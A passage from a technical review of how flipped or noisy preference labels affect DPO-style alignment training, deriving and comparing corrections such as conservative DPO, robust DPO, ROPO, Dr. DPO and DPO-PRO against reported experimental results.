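$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\gamma}\right)$$

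where r is the large model's score and γ is a temperature that makes the picks less predictable as it rises.

At γ = 1, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so each label is one random person's vote, which is what DPO's derivation assumes. But the experiment counts a label as noise whenever it favors the lower-scoring response. Interpolating between the temperatures that Gao and colleagues list gives a noise rate at γ = 1 of about 21% for summaries and 29% for dialogue. Noise rates this high can therefore arise even if every labeler reports their preference correctly.

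At other temperatures, DPO with unlimited data would settle where βh equals the score difference divided by γ, which is the same result as multiplying β by γ. On summaries, 40% noise required γ = 3.9, which makes a β of 0.5 act like one of 1.95. Stochastic noise thus keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, but it doesn't change which response the model should favour.

At any given noise rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that only the rate matters. Stochastic and Gaussian noise were almost bound to do similar harm because they are nearly the same process. A logistic curve and a normal curve almost coincide once they are scaled to produce the same noise rate, and each response appeared in only one pair, so an error in its score affected only that pair.

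Random noise is more distinct because it affects clear pairs as often as close ones. At a 30% noise rate in the dialogue task, a pair with a score gap of 3 has a 30% chance of a random flip but only a 6% chance of a stochastic one. All three kinds of noise still do similar harm, partly because they alter each label independently and favour no type of response, so they mostly weaken the average training signal without changing its direction. There was also little room for a difference to appear, since the harm below a 30% noise rate was small for every kind, and at 50% all three turn the labels into coin flips.

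Real errors often favour one type of response. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes the same mistake on thousands of pairs. Independent Gaussian noise does not reproduce this pattern.

### Regularisation failed, and filtering had privileged information

Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage. Raising β did not help, and it sometimes made the results worse for summaries with random or stochastic noise. This makes sense, since noisy labels already lead DPO to smaller margins and a higher β shrinks them further. Raising the dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training, did significant harm.

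Filtering worked better. The filter converted the gap between the large model's two scores into a confidence between 0.5 and 1 and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which keeps only pairs with a score gap of at least 1.39, removed more than half of the data but still improved performance at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise, because those kinds of noise mostly affect close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance in every case.

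The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels and scored the results. Nobody has such a model in practice, and a developer who did could correct every label. The filter removed pairs based only on the size of the score gap, regardless of whether the label agreed with it, so the noise rate under random flips stayed the same at every threshold. The experiment therefore shows what removing close pairs can achieve when the close pairs are known exactly. A developer with an imperfect reward model would remove some clear pairs and keep some close ones.

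### Newer models and existing datasets

Gao and colleagues expected their findings to hold for other models and training methods but had not tested this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, used the same two tasks with the newer and larger models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They randomly reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in existing preference pairs and had GPT-5 compare the trained model with the fine-tuned starting model.

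The table gives win rates in percent for ordinary DPO against the fine-tuned starting model, except in the row for Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. The opponent in that row is DPO trained on unflipped labels, so 50% means the flips did no harm. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, three times at each flip rate. Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the content of each pair.

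| Study | Model and data | Flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | Random | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Random | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Random | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Pair-dependent | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
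| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH Golden | Pair-dependent | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Pair-dependent | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Pair-dependent | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

Performance declines steadily as more labels are randomly flipped, and the decline steepens somewhat. Across both of Wang and colleagues' models and both tasks, the first 20-point increase in the flip rate lowered win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and the next 20-point increase lowered it by 8.5 to 10.9. Luo and colleagues' model lost about four points at each of the first two increases in the flip rate and seven at the third. Repeated runs at the same flip rate had standard deviations of at most 1.8 points, so chance doesn't explain the decline.

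Part of the steepening comes from using win rates, which cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is far ahead can get noticeably worse without losing many more comparisons. Odds have no such ceiling. On summaries, Llama's odds of winning were 2.6 to 1 without added flips, 1.8 to 1 at 20% and 1.3 to 1 at 40%, so each step multiplied them by about 0.7. On dialogue, the two steps multiplied the odds by 0.70 and 0.56, so some steepening remained.

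The opponent a model is judged against also affects how large a loss looks. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tests SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and reports an average score of 24.9 on two chat benchmarks with 10% of preference labels flipped and 23.1 with 20% flipped. The model was winning only a quarter of its comparisons at 10%, so the drop of 1.8 points is a relative loss of about 7%.

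Added flips are also not the same as total noise. Wang and colleagues warn that their unmodified datasets already contain errors. If a share ε₀ of the labels is wrong before the researchers reverse a random share f, the total becomes

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 + f\,(1 - 2\varepsilon_0)$$

because some reversals correct existing errors. With 20% wrong at the start, adding 20% gives 32% and adding 40% gives 44%. On that assumption, Wang and colleagues' experiment covers 24 points of noise instead of 40, and DPO lost 6.5 to 8 points of win rate for every ten points of actual noise.

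Wang and colleagues also tested reward models by having each one choose the best of 20 responses from the fine-tuned model. As added label flips rose from 0% to 40%, the win rate of the chosen responses fell by about 10 points on both tasks for Llama and by 18 to 20 points for Qwen. Training a separate reward model therefore did not remove the problem. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it didn't test whether the KL penalty would have limited the damage.

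### Flips that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when both responses are long. To imitate this, Xu and colleagues gave each pair a flip score based on six features: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and implicit DPO scores. They reversed the label of every pair whose flip score exceeded a threshold, and tuned the formula so that this flipped the desired share of labels. In the example they plot, the flip score has a correlation of 0.95 with average length.

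This method reverses almost all the labels in one region of the dataset and leaves the rest unchanged. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, since most labels in that region would still be wrong.

Flipping 10% of the labels reduced DPO's win rate from 87% to 34% on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with higher-quality generations as the chosen responses. The starting model's win rate was far higher than 34%. The model trained on the flipped labels still ordered 93.5% of test pairs correctly, which illustrates Wills and colleagues' warning that correct ordering doesn't guarantee good writing. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in win rate to the large difference between the chosen and rejected responses in this dataset.

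The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The win rate fell from 67% to 56% at 20% flips, then rose to about 64% at 30% and 40%, even though the accuracy of the ordering kept falling to 52%, close to chance. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, too small to explain an eight-point rebound. The rebound may be due to variation between training runs, which the researchers did not measure. They also tuned the flip formula to each target rate, so the 30% setting may have reversed different kinds of pairs than the 20% setting.

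The drop between 0% and 10% flipped labels on UltraFeedback also reflects a change in the training pairs. Xu and colleagues removed pairs with small score gaps before flipping labels, which left 42,400 of 61,100, but the run without flips used all 61,100.

Their result tables have no runs with random flips at the same rates, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from flips depending on the pair. Luo and colleagues make that comparison in a simulation, where the true preference is a direction in a space of features and DPO estimates it. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the estimate was 22 degrees off with random flips and 34 degrees off when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The total error, which also counts the strength of the estimated preference, rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. This fits the idea that random flips mainly weaken what the model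 learns, while pair-dependent flips also redirect it. A simulation with a handful of features can't show how large the effect is in a language model.

Noise that depends on the pair could also be less harmful, if the flips fall on near-ties. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, report evidence for this with Llama-3.2-3B, though they use unusual labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Random flips lowered the win rate, but flips concentrated on pairs of similar preference strength left it between 54% and 59% at every temperature they tried.

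They conclude that their method is robust to realistic noise. But at the highest temperature, 16, the flips are barely concentrated on pairs with similar scores. Even when two responses' scores differ by nine points, the most a scale from 1 to 10 allows, the label flips 36% of the time. One of the two variants they tested had its best win rate at this temperature. Labels this close to random carry little information, so the result may mean that the labels contributed little to performance, although that is hard to reconcile with the decline under random flips.

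### What else "sensitive" could mean

Researchers who call preference training sensitive to noise usually mean that noise lowers the average win rate, which the experiments measure directly. Random flips lower it moderately up to about 30% noise and much more near 50%. Pair-dependent flips can do great damage at 10% noise, as the collapse on HH Golden shows, at least with a 1-billion-parameter model and very dissimilar responses.

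A developer may care more about prompts where people disagree, for example over whether to answer or refuse a sensitive request. Average scores can stay constant even when behaviour on these prompts changes completely. For example, if noise made a model refuse more often on half of them and less often on the other half, the gains and losses could cancel. None of these experiments reports separate results for such prompts.

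Gao and colleagues' design could not reveal such changes, because their reward model gives each response a single score. In that simulated population, a close vote always means the two responses are almost equally good, so learning the wrong order makes almost no difference to the judge. Among real people, a close vote may mean that 40% strongly want the answer that lost.

Sensitivity could also mean that the trained model depends on which annotators the developer happened to ask. Suppose two developers collect one vote on each of the same pairs, from different people. Their labels will conflict on 48% of the pairs with p* = 0.6 and on 18% of those with p* = 0.9. The two models could have the same win rate but answer many prompts differently.

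The error bars in these studies do not capture this variation. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds, and Luo and colleagues used three, but neither team compared labels from different groups of people. *PLC-DPO* (2026), whose benchmark Luo and colleagues adopted, uses the same flipped labels for every training method at a given noise rate. This makes the comparison between methods fair but doesn't show how much the results depend on which labels were flipped.

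Datasets that keep individual votes would allow a direct test. MultiPref has four votes on each pair, so a researcher could train one model on one vote per pair and a second on a different annotator's vote for each pair. Training two more models on identical votes with different random seeds would show how much models differ because of training randomness alone. Any additional difference between the first two models would come from the choice of annotators.

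## Losses that correct for or resist flipped labels

Random flips weaken DPO's training signal because each wrong label cancels a correct one. Several researchers have tried to compensate by changing the loss. Most of their methods assume that every pair has a correct label, which a slip or a misreading reverses with probability ε, the flip rate. They take ε to be below one half and the same for all pairs.

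Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat the correct label as a random draw from a Bradley-Terry population, so it favours response A with probability p*. After the flips, the recorded label favours A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p^* + \varepsilon\,(1-p^*) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p^*$$

When ε = 0.2 and p* = 0.9, an average of 74% of a pair's labels favor A. Flips move this share toward one half but never past it. With enough labels, a developer would still learn which response is more popular, but would need to know ε to learn by how much.

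### Conservative DPO stops at a finite margin

One way to allow for flipped labels is to include the flip rate, ε, in the predicted probability of each label. If σ(βh) is the model's probability that the chosen response is really preferred, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh), and training can minimise the negative logarithm of this probability. Christiano and colleagues did the equivalent for their simulated robots by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, which amounts to a 5% flip rate.

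Chowdhury and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to derive a simpler loss that is never smaller than this one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})$$

Here L(chosen, rejected) is the usual DPO loss, −log σ(βh), and L(rejected, chosen) is the same loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−βh). Eric Mitchell proposed this version in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO. It uses label smoothing, an established technique for training classifiers, to count each label as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen response and ε of a vote for the rejected one. At ε = 0.2, one label has the same effect as a four-to-one vote for the chosen response.

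The margin therefore settles where σ(βh) = 1 − ε, or

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Beyond this point the loss rises again, and training narrows the margin. The limit can still be very loose. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds settle at about a million to one for ε = 0.2 and 58 to one for ε = 0.4. The limit is the same for every label, whether 51% or 100% of people would agree with it.

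### Robust DPO recovers the clean loss on average

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Two equations determine it. Write L₊ for the DPO loss when the label favours A and L₋ for the loss when it favours B, and let M₊ and M₋ be the corrected losses for the same two labels. If the correct label is A, the recorded label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, and the reverse holds if the correct label is B. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

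$$(1-\varepsilon)M_+ + \varepsilon M_- = L_+, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)M_- + \varepsilon M_+ = L_-$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and subtracting ε times the second eliminates M₋. The factor left on M₊ is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. In terms of the recorded label, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

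This is robust DPO. To check it, suppose that A is the correct label. The expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_+ = L_+$$

The L₋ terms cancel, which leaves the loss on the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on the form of L, so the same correction works for reward models and other preference losses.

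### The two corrections pull in opposite directions

Conservative and robust DPO start from the same assumption about flips, but they change the margin in opposite ways. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly βh, because −log σ(−βh) = −log σ(βh) + βh. Substituting this into the two losses gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \varepsilon\,\beta h, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h$$

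Conservative DPO penalises a wide margin, whereas robust DPO rewards one. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin wider at ε = 0.2, omitting the common factor β.

| Scaled margin βh | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (model contradicts the label) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

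When a pair has only one label, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows. Under robust DPO, the size of that gradient never falls below 0.33, so the loss decreases without limit and almost linearly. A flipped label therefore moves its own pair's margin further in the wrong direction under robust DPO than under DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that correct labels outnumber flipped ones. At the start of training with 20% flips, the average push toward the correct response is 0.83 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, the same as DPO's push on clean labels. The correction works only to the extent that the pairs share parameters. If a network memorises each pair separately, the correction makes the errors larger.

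Combining the correction with DPO's loss pushes the margin up without limit. With IPO's squared loss, the same correction gives a finite target margin of 1/(2τ(1 − 2ε)). At τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the correction raises the target odds from 148 to one to about 4,200 to one.

Chowdhury and colleagues reject both conservative DPO and the exact flip likelihood because neither loss equals the clean loss in expectation. The objection is sound for conservative DPO. If the true share of labels for A is p* = 0.9 and the flip rate is ε = 0.2, flips reduce that share to 0.74 and smoothing reduces it again to 0.64, so conservative DPO ends up further from 0.9 than ordinary DPO. But the exact likelihood loss is lowest when the predicted share of recorded labels matches the actual share, which happens at σ(βh) = p*. With enough labels, it therefore has the same optimum as robust DPO, and its gradient shrinks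 on labels that strongly contradict the model. Chowdhury and colleagues did not include the exact likelihood in their experiments.

### How much data the correction needs

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average but varies more from label to label. Its standard deviation around the clean loss is 0.67βh at ε = 0.2 and 2.4βh at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for a log-linear policy, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. With n pairs and d parameters, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most of order

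$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where γ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of margins. If the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well, the shortfall in expected reward has the same order.

At a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach the same accuracy. Im and Li's theorem has the same growth with the flip rate. Robust DPO needs 25 times as many pairs at 40% flips and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50%, its loss divides by zero. The bound is weaker when all of a network's layers are trained, because it has an extra term that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

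The theory assumes that the developer knows ε, which in practice requires tuning. For a pair where a share p̃ of many labels favours A, robust DPO aims for a preference of

$$\frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the true flip rate is 10%, the developer assumes 20%, and the pair has p* = 0.9. The expected share of labels for A is 0.82. The formula then gives a "preference" of 1.03, which is above 1, so the loss has no finite minimum even with unlimited labels. Here, overestimating the flip rate makes the margin grow without limit, as unanimous votes do in DPO.

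### Results for robust DPO

The main experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues suits their assumption well, because every pair had a right answer and there were no near-ties. GPT-2-large completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier determined the right answer by scoring how positive each completion was. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped.

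After 1,000 training steps with flipped labels, robust DPO had an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 with flipped labels, SLiC 0.90 and IPO 0.82. Conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO, raising the score from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87, while the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

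They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The order was the same for GPT-2-large. But the researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO with GPT-2-large. They used the same value for conservative DPO, which might have done better with a smaller one.

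Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found a smaller benefit in *ROPO*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random, and searched for the best ε at each flip rate. Without added flips, ordinary DPO beat robust DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. At 20% flips, DPO was ahead on all three datasets with Mistral, and robust DPO was ahead on all three with Llama. At 40%, robust DPO was ahead in all six combinations, by half a point to 11 points. The tests used 500 or 805 prompts, so the smallest leads could easily be due to chance.

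These results suggest that the correction becomes useful between 20% and 40% added flips and slightly worsens results on cleaner data. They are less informative about conservative DPO, which scored far below the other methods in some settings. Liang and colleagues print its formula with the two weights swapped, which would train the model toward the rejected response. If their code had the same mistake, the low scores are not evidence against label smoothing.

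### When flips leave the best model unchanged

Robust DPO needs to know the flip rate. Some losses have the same minimiser at every flip rate below one half, and these are called noise-tolerant. A simple condition is enough. For every pair and every setting of the model, the losses for the two possible labels must add up to the same constant:

$$\ell_+ + \ell_- = C$$

To prove this, let R be the average loss of a model on correct labels. If every label flips with probability ε, the expected loss becomes

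$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(C - R) = (1-2\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon C$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model, and 1 − 2ε is positive, so whichever model minimises R also minimises the loss with flips.

The proof requires the same flip rate on every pair. If the rate varies, each pair's loss has its own factor 1 − 2ε, so pairs with higher flip rates get less weight. This can change which model is best if no single setting of the shared parameters is best for every pair. The rate can also exceed one half in some region of the data, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues that reversed nearly every label in such a region. The factor is then negative there, and the loss favours the wrong responses.

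DPO fails the condition because its two losses add up to 1.39 when βh is 0 and to 4.04 when βh is 4. Liang and colleagues prove that flips change the preference DPO learns at its optimum by 2ε|p* − ½|. At p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, σ(βh) is 0.74 instead of 0.9, which at β = 0.1 reduces the odds from about 3.5 billion to one to about 35,000 to one. IPO fails too, because flips shrink its target by the factor 1 − 2ε. In both cases the optimum still favours the correct response, but by too small a margin, which may do little harm when the margin is enormous to begin with.

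### Tolerating flips erases disagreement

If everyone prefers A in a pair but 40% of the labels are flipped, 60% of the recorded labels favour A on average. A second pair with p* = 0.6 and no flips produces the same distribution of labels. A noise-tolerant loss by definition leads to the same model with flips as without them, so it must treat the preference in the first pair as unanimous. Because the labels on the second pair have the same distribution, it must treat that 60% preference as unanimous too.

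The algebra shows the same thing. If a share p of the labels favours A, a loss that satisfies the condition has the expected value

$$p\,\ell_+ + (1-p)(C-\ell_+) = (2p-1)\,\ell_+ + (1-p)\,C$$

For any p above one half, this is lowest where ℓ₊ is lowest. A symmetric loss could be designed to have its minimum at a finite margin, but that margin would be the same for a 51% preference as for a 100% one.

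Overriding a minority of annotators is right if their labels are mistakes, as in the arithmetic example, but in the necklace example it removes a real preference. Ordinary DPO already exaggerates such a majority's preference, but with pooled votes and β = 0.1 the odds favoring the majority's choice stop at 58 to one.

In principle, robust DPO can preserve disagreement, since it corrects only for the flip rate the developer specifies. But the developer cannot tell from a pair's labels how much of the minority vote comes from flips. The table gives the odds of A to B at β = 0.1 for a pair with many labels, 60% of which favor A.

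| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 25 to 1 | 165 to 1 |
| 20% | 11 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 30% | 5 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 40% | 2.2 to 1 | No limit |

A developer who tunes ε for the best average win rate may therefore suppress minority preferences unintentionally. If the judge applies a single standard, the developer can't detect this from the win rate. Asking annotators the same questions twice would help separate slips from stable opinions and so provide an independent estimate of ε.

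Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, object to treating people's votes as independent errors around one true score, arguing that people often disagree for systematic reasons. They leave training unchanged and instead choose among several candidate responses when the model answers a prompt. Their rule estimates how much people's ratings of each candidate vary and lowers the value of candidates with a wide spread, so a response that most people find good can beat one with a slightly higher average that some people dislike. This protects users from divisive answers, but everyone still gets the same answer.

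### ROPO's bounded loss

Liang and colleagues built a loss around a term that satisfies the noise-tolerance condition:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{bounded}} = \sigma(-\beta h)$$

This term is the probability the model assigns to the label being wrong. The probabilities for the two labels add to 1, so the condition holds with C = 1. The term never exceeds 1, whereas DPO's loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the label approaches 0. The size of the term's gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to σ(βh)σ(−βh), which is largest at zero margin and shrinks as the margin moves away from zero in either direction.

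Their full loss, Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), adds some of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{bounded}}\big)$$

The coefficient α sets the balance, and the main ROPO experiments use α = 14. On the pair from Huang and colleagues with βh = −5.5, DPO pushes about twice as hard as it does at zero margin, while ROPO pushes about a quarter as hard as it does at zero margin. ROPO's weaker push limits the damage if the label is flipped, but slows the correction if the model is wrong.

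Liang and colleagues kept the DPO term partly because it leads to softer preferences, which they say could help avoid discrimination against minorities. At α = 14, the term softens preferences only a little. For a pair with p* = 0.6, the slope of the full loss is zero at σ(βh) = 0.885. ROPO's optimum for a 60% preference is therefore roughly the same as DPO's for an 88% preference, and at β = 0.1 the odds come to about 700 million to one.

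ROPO also alternates training with a filtering step that removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that the model fits flipped labels badly. For each removed pair, the model writes three new responses to the prompt. ROPO pairs each new response, as the rejected one, with each of the two original responses and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. Liang and colleagues argue that the bounded term separates flipped labels from correct ones better than the DPO loss does. In their test on summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss.

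But both losses fall steadily as βh rises, so for any one model they rank the pairs in the same order. The better filtering must come from what the model has learned under each loss, because a model that has not fitted the flipped labels still ranks the responses in those pairs opposite to their labels. Models trained with DPO did seem to fit the flipped labels over time. With 20% flips on summaries, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

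The table shows win rates for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback as Liang and colleagues added each component.

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The loss alone did slightly worse than DPO without added flips and 3.7 points better at a 40% flip rate. The comparison without added flips is less reliable because its DPO figure comes from a model another team had already published.

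The complete method did much better on summaries. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rates were 75.8% for Mistral and 79.2% for Llama, against 49.6% and 35.2% for DPO. It also led by 16 and 22 points without added flips, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. The extra training responses could also explain some of that lead, but Liang and colleagues tested the components separately only on UltraFeedback, not on summaries.

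### Dr. DPO discounts pairs that fit badly

Another group of methods borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. With preference pairs, the worst case puts extra weight on pairs with a high loss, and many of those have flipped labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces a method, Dr. DPO, that shifts weight in the other direction. Its loss combines the DPO losses L_i of N pairs as

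$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-L_i/\beta'}\Big)$$

Each pair's weight in the update is proportional to exp(−L_i/β′), so pairs with a higher loss L_i count for less. A large β′ makes the weights nearly equal, which brings the method close to ordinary DPO.

At β′ = 1, exp(−L_i) equals σ(βh) for that pair. Minimising the loss then maximises the average of σ(βh), which is the same as minimising the average of ROPO's bounded term, so the two methods reach the same objective from different starting points. If the average covers the whole dataset, Dr. DPO at this setting is noise-tolerant, and it also treats a 60% preference as unanimous.

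*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also tests DPO with poor responses in the supervised fine-tuning data, which produce a worse reference model, while keeping the preference pairs the same. In a film-review task, DPO starting from the worse reference model earned less reward than DPO starting from the better one at the same KL divergence from their respective reference models. The rewards became equal when the divergence reached about 10. None of the corrections for flipped labels addresses this problem, since they all measure the margin relative to the reference model.

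### DPO-PRO guards against error in the preference

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that uncertainty about prompts and responses matters much less than uncertainty about the preference between them. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore starts from an estimated preference q for each pair, such as a vote share or a judge's probability. It then trains for the worst preference p in a range around q:

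$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The worst value is always the endpoint of the range that least supports the model's current ordering. If the model favours A, the loss uses q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and if it favours B, the loss uses q + √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1. This takes one line of arithmetic per pair, so it adds almost no computation to training.

When q = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO would settle at odds of 58 to one. With ρ = 0.008, DPO-PRO replaces q with 0.556 once the model favours A, and the odds settle at about 10 to one. With ρ = 0.1, it replaces q with 0.445 if the model favours A and 0.755 if the model favours B, so training pushes the margin back to zero from either side. At ρ = 0.1, the best model keeps the reference model's odds for every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65. A noise-tolerant loss would do the opposite and move those pairs all the way to the majority's side.

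The standard error of a vote share from m annotators is √(p*(1 − p*)/m), so setting ρ = 1/m makes the range allow for roughly one standard error. By this measure, ρ = 0.1 suits ten annotators and ρ = 0.008 suits 125. The match with standard error fails for a unanimous vote, because the range has zero width when q is 0 or 1. With one annotator per pair, q is always 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO in the case where sampling error is largest. Kim and colleagues suggest first smoothing such labels to ε and 1 − ε.

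They tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. A reward model supplied the true preferences, and they mixed each one with its reverse to simulate flip rates of 30% and 60%. Both the reward model and GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | Reward model, 0% | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o mini, 0% | 30% | 60% |
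|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

When the reward model is the judge, Dr. DPO scores highest at 30% noise in Kim and colleagues' figures, and plain DPO also beats DPO-PRO, although their text says DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. The order at 30% is the same when GPT-4o mini is the judge, and under that judge both DPO and Dr. DPO also beat DPO-PRO without noise.

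DPO-PRO has its clearest advantage when 60% of the labels are flipped, which makes most of them wrong. Every simulated preference then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and favors the response that was originally less preferred, so a method does best by learning as little as possible from the labels. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's optimum in this setting is the reference model. DPO-PRO leads here because it ignores the labels rather than learning from them, which is sensible if a developer knows that they are bad.

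The other test came from a maternal health programme in which a language model writes formulas for deciding which women should receive phone calls. An AI judge had compared each pair of formulas ten times, which gave a genuine estimate of q. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. The order reversed with 30% noise, when DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled as its labels got worse, which its theory doesn't predict. Kim and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so much of DPO-PRO's lead at 30% noise could be due to chance.

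## Objectives that aim at the share of votes

A noise-tolerant loss treats the minority's votes as mistakes and overrides them. Other methods keep those votes in the training target by replacing the winner with a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 such as the vote share, so a two-to-one vote for response A becomes 0.67.

### A soft label equals a row for every vote

The usual loss for a soft label p̂ is the cross-entropy

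$$-\,\hat p \log \sigma(\beta h) \;-\; (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

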